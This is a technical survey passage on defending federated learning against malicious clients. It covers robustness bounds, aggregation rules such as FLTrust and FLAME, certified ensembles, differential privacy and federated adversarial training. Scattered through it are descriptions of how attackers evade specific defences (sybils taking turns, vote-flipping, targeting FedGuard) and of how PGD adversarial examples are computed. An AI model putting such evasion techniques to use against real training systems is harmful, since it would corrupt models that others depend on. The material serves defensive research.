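### The error that heterogeneous clients leave

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that when data is heterogeneous, no training method can always avoid an error of order $\delta\zeta^2$, where $\zeta^2$ bounds the spread of honest gradients. But assuming a single bound for all of training is often unrealistic. Suppose two clients have gradients $\theta$ and 0 at parameter $\theta$. Their average squared distance from the mean is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without bound as $\theta$ does.

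Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the permitted spread grow with the overall gradient:

$$\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\lVert \nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Here $L_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $L$ is the average loss of the honest clients. $G$ measures the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the overall gradient is zero. $B$ measures how fast the disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. The two clients above have $G=0$ and $B=1$, because the model $\theta=0$ is optimal for both.

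They proved that no method can guarantee a bounded error unless

$$\frac{m}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

This breakdown point is one half when $B=0$, one third when $B=1$ and one quarter when $B^2=2$. Below it, the excess loss $\varepsilon$ that a method can guarantee is still at least

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8c}\cdot\frac{m}{n-(2+B^2)m}\cdot G^2$$

where $c$ is the smallest curvature of the honest loss. With 12 attackers among 50 clients, the middle fraction is 0.46 for $B=0$, 0.86 for $B=1$ and 6 for $B^2=2$. The same attackers can therefore do 13 times as much unavoidable damage if the honest clients are different enough.

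The proof uses two cases that the server cannot tell apart. One group of $m$ clients has its lowest loss at some point $z$, and a second group of $m$ has its lowest loss at zero. The remaining clients' loss is also lowest at zero, but it is nearly flat, so they hardly influence the best model. The right model is near $z$ if the second group is malicious, and zero if the first group is. The server receives the same information in both cases, so whatever model it chooses is wrong in at least one of them. $G$ and $B$ limit how far apart the two right models can be.

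One experiment gave each of ten honest clients images of a single MNIST digit and added between one and nine attackers who reversed their gradients. Four robust rules, all combined with nearest-neighbour mixing (described below), failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, whereas the older theory had put the limit at one half.

If $G=0$, the lower bound is zero, the same exception Karimireddy and colleagues made for models large enough to fit every client's data. Their proof still requires $B^2$ to stay below a limit that shrinks as the share of attackers grows, so fitting all the data is not enough alone to guarantee that a large model is safe.

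Real clients also estimate their gradients from small batches, which adds noise. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, showed that without momentum, the remaining squared gradient is of order

$$\frac{\kappa(G^2+V)}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the noise in one client's gradient. Client momentum removes $V$ from this expression but leaves $G^2$. They confirmed the difference on MNIST with 17 honest clients and no attackers. When clients had similar data and used one example per batch, momentum brought the robust rules close to plain averaging. When clients had very different data and used 64 examples per batch, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules stayed behind.

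They also proved that no better bounds hold for all rules with a given $\kappa$. Their proof uses an artificial rule that makes the largest permitted error in a harmful direction every round. The trimmed mean or Krum may do better in practice, so the result limits what can be proved from $\kappa$ alone but doesn't predict a particular rule's accuracy.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) treats the output of a robust aggregation rule as a gradient with a small error. Researchers can then speed up optimisation with existing methods for inexact gradients, instead of writing a separate proof for each defence.

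### Mixing updates before applying a rule

Robust rules work better when honest updates are similar, so the server can make the updates more alike before applying a rule. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in groups of $b$, and applies a rule such as the median to the averages. This reduces the variance between honest groups by a factor of $b$, but one attacker contaminates a whole group. With groups of two, five attackers among 25 clients can contaminate up to five of the 13 averages, raising the malicious share from 20% to as much as 38%.

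Bucketing improved accuracy on skewed MNIST data without any attackers. With groups of two, accuracy rose from 90% to 93% for Krum, from 80% to 96% for the median and from 83% to 97% for the geometric median. Centred clipping reached 99% with or without bucketing. Under the mimic attack, with five of 25 clients malicious, bucketing raised accuracy from 37% to 53% for Krum and from 79% to 91% for the geometric median. The plain mean was still slightly more accurate than the geometric median, at 93%.

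The result also depends on how the shuffle groups the attackers. In the seven-client example, groups of two give four averages, one of them from a single client. The two attackers land in different groups six times out of seven, and two of the four averages then include a malicious update. Karimireddy and colleagues' formula for the group size gives 1 here, which means no bucketing.

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues avoided the shuffling with nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), which replaces every update with the average of the $n-m$ updates closest to it, including itself. The server then applies a robust rule to these averages. The mixing adds computation that grows as $n^2d$, the same rate as Krum's.

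When both attackers in the example send −20, the five updates nearest to each honest update, counting itself, are the five honest ones, so mixing changes all five to 1.36. It changes each malicious update to −7.46. The median, trimmed mean and Krum then return 1.36. But mixing does not help when both attackers send 0.7, because most of the honest updates are closer to 0.7 than to the honest update of 3.0. The median of the mixed values is then 0.82 or 0.90, depending on how the server breaks a tie.

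Allouah and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST with very skewed data ($\alpha=0.1$) and four attackers among 17 clients. The table shows the lowest accuracy over five attacks. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

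These figures use the best accuracy each run reached during training, so the final models may have been worse. Still, NNM improved every rule by at least 17 points, while bucketing made the geometric median worse.

The theory behind NNM is weaker than these results suggest. It limits the new coefficient to

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8m}{n-m}(\kappa+1)$$

which has the best possible order when attackers are rare. But the factor of 8 means that the bound can be lower than the original $\kappa$ only if fewer than one client in nine is malicious. The experiment had nearly one in four, so its gains are an empirical finding that the bound does not explain.

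### How many attackers to assume

Assuming too few attackers voids the guarantee, but assuming too many also has a cost. If the server prepares for $\hat m$ attackers and there are really $m$, the unavoidable squared gradient is of order

$$\frac{\hat m\,G^2}{n-m-\hat m}$$

according to *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025). With five real attackers among 50 clients, the fraction is 0.125 if the server assumes five, 0.36 if it assumes 12 and 0.8 if it assumes 20.

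Robust rules can introduce error even if every client is honest. Ruan and colleagues cite a proof that any rule that tolerates $m$ attackers among $n$ clients may then miss the true mean by a squared distance of at least $m/(n-m)$ times the spread. For a rule that tolerates 12 attackers among 50 clients, this is 0.32 times the spread. A test of a robust rule therefore needs a run without attackers, with the same $\hat m$.

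The right setting can also change from round to round. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that malicious clients can behave honestly in some rounds and attack in others, so a rule with a fixed setting sometimes throws away good updates and sometimes lets bad ones through. Even when the attackers never change their behaviour, the number selected varies because the server samples clients at random. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server samples 50 clients, raising the setting from ten to 14 covers most of the rounds with more than ten attackers, but in a round with exactly ten it raises the fraction given above from 0.33 to 0.54.

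## Defences that filter, clip, certify or repair

The aggregation rules in the previous section compare updates from a single round. Other defences use extra information, such as each client's past updates or a few clean examples on the server, and some act only after training. Each of these defences tends to fail first where its extra information is missing or wrong.

### Limiting size and adding noise

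Norm clipping with noise asks the least of the server. The server clips each update to a size limit $M$, averages the results and adds Gaussian noise $z$ with standard deviation $s$ to every parameter:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_i\rVert/M)} + z\right)$$

If the limit $M$ is 3, the server scales an update of size 12 down to a quarter of its strength. The noise is meant to blur any backdoor that survives the clipping. The server could instead discard oversized updates, but Sun and colleagues treated clipping and discarding as equivalent, because an attacker who knows $M$ will keep updates just below it.

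The amount of noise is easy to get wrong. Sun and colleagues give 0.025 as the variance in their text but as the standard deviation in a figure, and treating it as the variance gives six times as much noise. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) describes the same defence with noise proportional to $M$ instead. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) tested it with a setting of 0.0025. A test should report the standard deviation of the noise actually added to each parameter.

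Clipping relies on backdoor attacks needing larger updates than honest training. *FTA* (2023) describes an attack with flexible triggers that needs only a small update, and clipping weakened it less than it weakened the other attacks in the comparison. Adding more noise is a poor remedy because, in next-word prediction, the settings that defeated the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

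### Reversing parameters on which clients disagree

Ozdayi and colleagues let clients vote on each parameter. Every update counts as a vote of +1 or −1, depending on whether it would raise or lower the parameter. If the votes add up to at least a threshold $\theta$ in either direction, the server applies the average as usual. Otherwise it applies the average with its sign reversed:

$$\eta_j = \begin{cases}\eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\Delta_{i,j})\right| \ge \theta\\ -\eta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

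The defence assumes that a few attackers make large changes to parameters on which honest clients' updates do not agree. The vote on those parameters is close, so the server moves the model away from the backdoor. The threshold has to exceed the number of attackers, because otherwise they could meet it by themselves.

This robust learning rate assumes that honest clients agree on the parameters that matter, so heterogeneous data is the first problem. If ten honest clients vote at random on a parameter and $\theta$ is 4, the server reverses that parameter's update 66% of the time. The convergence proof requires reversals less than 25% of the time.

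The rule also gives an untargeted attacker a new way to attack. Suppose eight honest clients vote six to two for raising a parameter. Two attackers who vote against make it six to four, the total drops from 4 to 2, and the server reverses the parameter's update. Ozdayi and colleagues did not test this, because their attacker only poisoned data to plant a backdoor.

### Comparing clients with one another

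FoolsGold looks for clients that are suspiciously alike. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) designed it against sybils, which are many fake clients under one person's control. The server adds up each client's past updates and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of totals, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It counts only the parameters that matter most to the model's output. Each client then gets a learning rate based on its closest match:

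$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

Here $H_i$ is client $i$'s total. An honest client may happen to resemble a sybil, so the server first reduces each client's similarity to any other client that has a closer match elsewhere. It then rescales the rates so that the highest is 1, and stretches them so that low rates become 0. Two sybils with a similarity of 0.99 each start with a rate of 0.01 and end with no influence.

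FoolsGold does not need an honest majority, but it relies on attackers' updates being more alike than those of honest clients. In one test, it withstood 990 sybils with only ten honest clients. It performed worst against a single attacker, which has no other attackers' updates to match. Sybils can also evade it by taking turns, sending poison only when their accumulated updates look different enough from each other. At the strictest setting tested, this required at least ten sybils for each honest client opposing them.

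Studies disagree on how well FoolsGold works when honest clients have similar data. In the original experiments, it kept attack success below 1% even in this case, but Ozdayi and colleagues found that it then gave all clients nearly the same learning rate. *FLAME* (2021) found that FoolsGold completely stopped a backdoor on Reddit posts, where users differ a lot, but that the backdoor worked 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The later results are a reason to avoid FoolsGold when clients have similar data.

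FLAME, the defence that paper proposes, combines a filter with clipping and noise:

1. The server measures the angle between every pair of clients' models and groups the models with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that can leave outliers out of any group. It requires a group of more than half the clients and rejects everyone outside it.
2. It sets the clipping limit $S_t$ to the median size of all the updates, including those it rejected, and clips the remaining ones.
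3. It averages them and adds noise with standard deviation $\lambda S_t$.

FLAME's filter is meant to catch only the models that point in a very different direction from the rest. In one test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and varied how much data they poisoned to close the gap between themselves and the honest clients. Only 6% of the models FLAME rejected were poisoned. Adding clipping and noise to the filter cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero.

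The first assumption to fail is that most clients are honest, which has to be true in every round. *FLAME* reports that ordinary accuracy falls by less than 0.4% in all experiments, but its results include a drop from 84.3% to 79.3% under the edge-case attack. Anyone reimplementing the filter would also need to check whether it takes angles between complete models, as in the pseudocode, or between updates, as in the text.

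*FLAME* offers a proof that enough noise removes any backdoor, but only for linear models. The noise factor comes from differential privacy, discussed below:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

With the fairly strict values $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, $\lambda$ is 4.8. Each parameter would receive noise nearly five times the size limit for a whole update, and the model would learn nothing. Noise small enough to leave the model usable gives a far weaker guarantee.

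### Comparing clients with their own past

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, check whether each client is consistent over time. A client's gradient changes between rounds because the global model has moved, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how. The server can therefore predict client $i$'s next update from its last one:

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$$

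The server cannot compute the Hessian without the data, so it estimates one matrix $\hat H^t$ for all clients from recent changes in the global model and the aggregated updates. A client's suspicion score is the distance between its predicted and actual updates, averaged over a window of rounds. The server then tests whether the scores form more than one cluster. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups, removes the one with the higher scores and restarts training.

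FLDetector's formula needs an update from the same client in the previous round, so it cannot be used with phones. It also needs a single Hessian that fits every client. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023), which proposes a rival detector, attributes FLDetector's failures on very heterogeneous data to this single Hessian, and adds that averaging over past rounds hides a client that has only just turned malicious. FLDetector can also miss a client that relabels its data and then trains normally, because that client obeys the same equation as an honest one and its behaviour stays consistent over time.

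### Keeping clean data on the server

Comparing updates alone cannot protect a model against a malicious majority, but a few examples that the server trusts can help.

In FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, proposed, the server collects about 100 clean examples, called the root dataset. Each round it trains on them as a client would and obtains its own update $g_0$. Every client gets a trust score:

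$$TS_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\big)$$

The server rescales each update to the size of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by trust:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i TS_i}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

Three clients with cosines of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5 get two thirds, one third and none of the weight. Cutting negative scores to zero is essential. Without that step, the error on MNIST rose from 5% to 28% with no attacker, and to 90% under most attacks.

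Cao and colleagues also attacked FLTrust with a version of Fang's optimisation method adapted to this rule. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust's error was 20% under this attack and 18% without it, while a plain average had an error of 16% without an attack. FLTrust withstood the adapted attack with 40% to 60% of clients malicious, depending on the dataset. The proof allows any number of attackers, but its error bound grows with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples that factor is 100, so the proof gives little assurance about large networks.

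The root data has to resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing more and more of it from one class. These are the error rates:

| Share of root data from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, adapted attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
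| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On CIFAR-10 at 60%, the model's accuracy looks almost normal until someone attacks it, so an operator who checks only attack-free accuracy would not discover that the root data was too skewed to protect the model.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) measures each client's model on synthetic data to avoid collecting real examples. It compares this approach with other recent filters, such as FreqFed, which analyses a model's weights as frequencies, and FedREDefense, which flags models that the server cannot reconstruct accurately.

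### Claims to survive 90% malicious clients

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports good accuracy when 90% of clients are malicious. The server sends every client a tiny clean dataset, copied 100 times, and requires them to train on it alongside their own data. An honest client's model should then be very confident about those examples, and a corrupted model less confident. Before training starts, the server simulates honest clients and known attacks, and trains a classifier to tell them apart by their confidence.

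With 27 of 30 clients malicious and very skewed data ($\alpha=0.01$), FedGuard reached 93% on MNIST and FLTrust reached 27%, compared with 97% for plain averaging without attackers. But each defence had a clean dataset only 0.01% the size of the whole, which for MNIST is six or seven images, too few to include every digit. The original FLTrust experiments used 100 clean examples. The comparison shows that FedGuard needs less clean data, but it is weak evidence of how FLTrust performs as designed.

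The attacks were also mild. Jiang and colleagues' "Lie" attack adds random noise, whereas the original ALIE uses a calculated shift, and their "Krum" attack halves the parameters. None of the seven attacks targeted FedGuard itself. An obvious way to target it would be to train properly on the few clean images that every client receives and poison everything else. Until someone tests that, the 90% figure applies only to attackers who do not know about the defence.

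### Certified predictions

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular prediction. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the simplest construction, an ensemble. The server divides the clients into separate groups before training, each group trains its own global model, and the models vote on the class of each input.

Suppose 1,000 clients form 50 groups of 20, and 40 models label an image "3", eight label it "5" and two choose something else. One malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model. At worst it moves one vote from "3" to "5", which narrows the lead by two. The lead is 32, so 15 malicious clients leave "3" ahead by 25 to 23, and 16 could force a tie. In general, with $v_1$ votes for the winner and $v_2$ for the runner-up, the prediction is safe whenever

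$$m < \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}$$

This guarantee holds whatever the malicious clients send, in any number of rounds, and for inputs with or without a trigger. It ensures only that the prediction stays the same, and that prediction may be wrong. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and whose predictions $m$ attackers provably cannot change.

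Voting defences guarantee a prediction against only a small number of attackers. If 1,000 clients are split into 50 groups that each train a model, even a unanimous vote is safe against only 24 malicious clients. More groups would raise that number, but each model would learn from fewer clients and make more mistakes. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), Cao, Jia and Gong used random, overlapping groups and reached a certified accuracy of 88% on MNIST with 20 of 1,000 clients malicious. That is well below the accuracy of an ordinary model on MNIST, and one malicious hospital among ten would already exceed the 2% limit.

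*CRFL*, by Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), certifies a single model against backdoors. During training, the server clips the global model and adds noise to it every round. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the model and takes a majority vote of their predictions on each input. If the majority is clear, a small shift in the model's parameters could not have changed the result. The proof bounds how far a backdoor can shift the parameters, given the number of attackers, the share of data they poison, how much they scale their updates and the size of the trigger. The certificate no longer holds if an attack exceeds any of those limits, whereas the ensemble's certificate depends only on how many clients are malicious.

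### Repair after an attack

Sometimes the operator identifies the attackers only after they have damaged the model. Retraining from scratch without them works but needs every remaining client again. *FedRecover* (2022) has the server replay the training from stored records. The honest clients computed their old updates on poisoned global models, so the server corrects each one for the difference between the old model $\bar w_t$ and the recovered model $\hat w_t$:

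$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = \bar g_i^{\,t} + H_i^t(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

The estimates use FLDetector's formula with a separate Hessian for each client. With one shared Hessian, accuracy after recovery could be close to random guessing. Errors in the estimates build up, so the server requests real updates from clients in the first rounds, at regular intervals, whenever an estimate looks abnormal, and during final tuning.

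FedRecover depends on a correct list of attackers. If the detector misses one, the server replays that client's poisoned updates along with the honest ones. The server must also have stored every update, and the honest clients must still be available, which is more likely with hospitals than with phones.

### Secure aggregation hides what filters need

With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates, which is too little for most of the defences above:

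| Defence | What the server needs | When it acts | Can it work from sums? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping and noise | A size limit | Every round | Yes, if clients prove that they obey the limit |
| Robust learning rate | The votes on each parameter | Every round | Yes, if clients prove that their votes are valid |
| FoolsGold | Each client's past updates | Every round | No |
| FLAME | Each client's model | Every round | No |
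| FLDetector | Each client's recent updates | After a window of rounds | No |
| FLTrust, FedGuard | Clean data and each client's update or model | Every round | No |
| Ensembles | One model per group | At prediction | Yes, one sum per group |
| FedRecover | All past updates and a list of attackers | After the attack | No |

Clipping still needs a range proof, a cryptographic proof that a hidden number lies within given limits, so that a client could show that its encrypted update is small enough. In 2019, Sun and colleagues considered efficient range proofs for this purpose an open research problem.

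The server can also run secure aggregation within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group sums. This reveals more than a single overall sum would and, as with bucketing, one attacker corrupts a whole group's sum. If 6,500 phones form 65 groups of 100 and 0.1% of phones are malicious, about 10% of the groups contain an attacker, which a median can handle. If 1% are malicious, about 63% of the groups contain an attacker, so the median's guarantee no longer holds.

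Other designs filter updates without showing the server the data the filter uses. RFLPA, a 2024 system by Mai, Yan and Pang, splits each update into secret shares among the clients, who together compute FLTrust's cosine similarities. DiverseFL uses secure hardware. According to Jiang and colleagues, each client uploads a few representative samples to a protected part of the server, which uses them to guide training. This also helps with heterogeneous data, because the server can judge a hospital, for example, using data from its own patients. However, a malicious client can choose bad samples.

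### Differential privacy as a defence, and as cover

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one participant can affect the result of a computation. If a training method is differentially private at the client level, adding or removing one client changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small probability $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and more privacy.

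The same limit applies to attackers. Ignoring $\delta$, $m$ malicious clients can raise the probability of a successful backdoor by at most a factor of $e^{m\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=1$, this factor is about 20 for three attackers, which is useful if the backdoor was otherwise very unlikely, but about 22,000 for ten, which gives no real protection. The limit holds only if the server enforces the clipping.

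The noise lowers accuracy. In the *FLAME* experiments, a defence based on differential privacy removed the backdoor on CIFAR-10 but left accuracy at 79%, compared with 92% for training without attacks or defences. To limit such losses, Sun and colleagues used a version they called "weak", which adds too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

Under local differential privacy, clients don't trust the server and add the noise themselves. This takes far more noise in total, and a malicious client can leave its share out. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, attacked three such systems with 20 clients. As expected with a plain average, two malicious clients raised one system's error on MNIST from 5% to 89%.

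Wang and colleagues also tested attacks on robust aggregation rules. The attackers reversed their training objective but kept their updates close enough to the honest ones for Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean to accept them. With 15% of clients malicious, the error under Multi-Krum exceeded 60% in two of the systems. With strong privacy ($\varepsilon\approx0.75$), 5% to 10% was enough for a highly effective attack. The noise that honest clients add spreads out their updates, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. Wang and colleagues gave the attackers an advantage by assuming that they could intercept every honest client's report. Noise can also ruin training without an attack. The third system stopped converging when $\varepsilon$ fell from 0.674 to 0.673.

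Earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues found that both local and central differential privacy weaken backdoors. The findings are compatible because a backdoor works only if a precise association survives the noise, while an untargeted attacker only has to add to the damage the noise already does.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved that some of this conflict is unavoidable, in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. They considered clients who hold $N$ examples each and do not trust the server. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, any method that is both private and robust has an error of at least

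$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 nN^2} + \frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2N^2} + \frac{m}{n}\,G^2$$

The first term is the error added by privacy alone, and the last is the error added by robustness when clients differ by $G$. The middle term appears only when a system provides both privacy and robustness, because the privacy noise helps hide attackers' updates. It is $m/d$ times the first term, so it is negligible for a large model.

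Common robust rules do much worse than the lower bound proved by Allouah and colleagues. Their guarantees allow an error proportional to the total spread of the updates, and privacy noise adds to that spread in all $d$ parameters. With 12 attackers among 50 clients, even the best possible robustness coefficient allows an error about 23 times the noise left in a plain average. Allouah and colleagues matched their bound with a rule that searches for the set of $n-m$ updates whose largest variation in any direction is smallest. For 50 clients and 12 attackers, the rule has 121 billion candidate sets to search.

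Later work looks for practical ways to combine privacy with robustness. *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the privacy noise to filter updates. An honest update consists largely of noise from a known distribution, so its statistics are predictable, and the server can reject updates that lack them. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025), each pair of clients shares a secret random seed, which they use to add noise that hides each update but largely cancels in the average. The server then applies an efficient robust filter. The accuracy comes close to what a fully trusted server could achieve, provided that the clients can set up the seeds without the server learning them.

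## Adversarial examples and federated adversarial training

Adversarial examples fool a finished model, and any client can compute them on the copy that the server sends it.

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) studies clients who use their copy of the shared model to attack other clients. One example is a spam filter that email users train together. A malicious participant trains honestly, then alters a message until its own copy of the filter lets it through, and sends it to the others, who run the same filter. Nothing unusual reaches the server, because the attacker alters the message on its own device after training. Aggregation rules and update filters therefore can't stop the attack, and one malicious client is enough, however many others take part.

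### How the attacker finds a perturbation

For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that increases the model's loss $L$ as much as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w,\ x+\delta,\ y)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value in the input. In a photograph with colour values from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8.

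Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose a model scales them to between 0 and 1 and adds them up with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. Raising every value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowering every value with a negative weight by the same amount increases the total by 0.96, while shifts of the same size in random directions typically move it by 0.02.

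Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds the right directions step by step:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x^k, y)\big)\right)$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss. Each step moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls back any value that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from the original. With $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, a value reaches its limit after four steps in the same direction. Further steps can still correct values whose best direction has changed. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes only one step.

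PGD needs the model's gradients. A client can compute them because it has the model, but an outsider has to train a substitute and hope the attack transfers. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with 40 clients, a FedAvg model that recognised attributes of celebrities' faces had 13% accuracy under attack from an outsider and 0% under attack from another client.

### Adversarial training

The most common defence is to train on the attacks. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbation within the budget:

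$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w,\ x+\delta,\ y)\right]$$

For each batch, the trainer runs PGD against the current model, then trains on the resulting images with their correct labels. This usually lowers clean accuracy, and *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that it takes 3 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training.

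*FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of adversarial training in a federated system. Each client replaces a share of every batch with adversarial examples computed against its own local model, and the server averages the results as usual. With 51 clients, evenly divided data and every client taking part in every round, the method worked nearly as well as central training on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, was 36% compared with 39% for central training, and clean accuracy was 70% compared with 75%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the gap in robust accuracy was larger, at 69% compared with 80%.

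Federated adversarial training worked less well in a more realistic test, with handwriting from 3,500 people and three clients per round. Training failed to converge when half or all of each batch was adversarial. Zizzo and colleagues stabilised it by making 10% of each batch adversarial for 200 rounds and then switching to 80%, which gave 34% robust and 72% clean accuracy. Ordinary federated training reached 0% robust and 83% clean accuracy. They found these settings by trial and error, which they note may not be possible in a real federated system because nobody can readily access the data.

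### Why differences between clients hurt more

Adversarial examples are harder to learn than clean ones, so a client needs more data to learn them well. A client with few pictures of dogs also produces few adversarial examples of dogs, and its model becomes even more biased towards the classes that are common in its data. Averaging many such models gives a poor global model.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, correct this bias in the loss function. Let $\pi_i^y$ be the share of client $i$'s examples that belong to class $y$, and $f^y$ the model's raw score for that class. For an adversarial example $\tilde x$, the client minimises

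$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(f^y(\tilde x)+\log\pi_i^y\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(f^l(\tilde x)+\log\pi_i^l\big)}$$

Suppose 90% of a client's pictures show cats and 10% show dogs. Training with the ordinary loss pushes the model to favour "cat" whatever the picture shows. With the added terms, a model that gives both classes equal raw scores already predicts 90% cat and 10% dog, so it does not have to learn that preference. A client with mostly dog pictures gets the opposite correction, and the two local models stay similar enough to average. The supporting proof assumes that a cat looks the same at every client, which would not hold for hospitals with different scanners.

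In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed decision-boundary-based federated adversarial training (DBFAT), which changes the local loss in two ways. It gives more weight to examples whose predicted class PGD can change in few steps, since these lie close to the boundary between classes. It also penalises the local model when its output on an adversarial image differs from the global model's output on the clean image.

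The table shows results for both methods on CIFAR-10 with skewed labels. "PGD-20" is PGD with 20 steps, and AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of strong attacks. The two experiments used different set-ups, so only rows from the same experiment are comparable.

| Experiment | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Plain adversarial training | 47.0% | 26.7% | 22.5% |
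| | CalFAT | 64.7% | 31.1% | 22.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Plain adversarial training | 15.3% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| | AVMixup, the best existing method | 48.2% | 24.3% | 19.4% |
| | DBFAT | 52.2% | 27.0% | 21.2% |

CalFAT raises clean accuracy by 18 points, but its gain in robustness nearly disappears under AutoAttack. It is still worth using, because operators would value that increase in accuracy without losing robustness.

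The evidence for DBFAT is weaker. In another comparison in the same paper, apparently on the same dataset, plain adversarial training reaches 47% clean accuracy on skewed data instead of 15%. AVMixup reaches 61% clean accuracy and 29% averaged over four attacks, both higher than DBFAT's 52% and 28% in the paper's later tests. DBFAT weights an example that takes $d_i$ steps to flip by $1 - d_i/\sum_j d_j$, where the sum runs over the batch. In a batch of 64 examples that take five steps on average, an example that flips after one step gets a weight of 0.997 and one that takes ten steps gets 0.969. It is hard to see how such similar weights could add almost 4 points of clean accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues report.

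A third approach weakens the attack used in training. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023) introduces *SFAT*, which relaxes the inner maximisation, on the theory that full-strength adversarial training makes local models diverge even when their data is alike. The paper reports gains both when clients' data is alike and when it differs. It also reports that federated adversarial training outperformed the centralised version on evenly mixed data, contrary to the results of Zizzo and colleagues.

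### Passing robustness to weaker clients

An old phone may lack the computing power for adversarial training. Hong and colleagues' method, FedRBN, lets such weak clients benefit from the adversarial training of strong ones through batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance. Adversarial images produce different means and variances from clean ones, so a client that trains adversarially keeps a separate set of these statistics for each. A weak client has only the clean set. The server estimates the missing set by averaging the strong clients' adversarial statistics, giving most weight to clients whose clean statistics resemble the weak client's. The weak client then trains on its clean images with both sets, which adapts the rest of its network to the estimated statistics.

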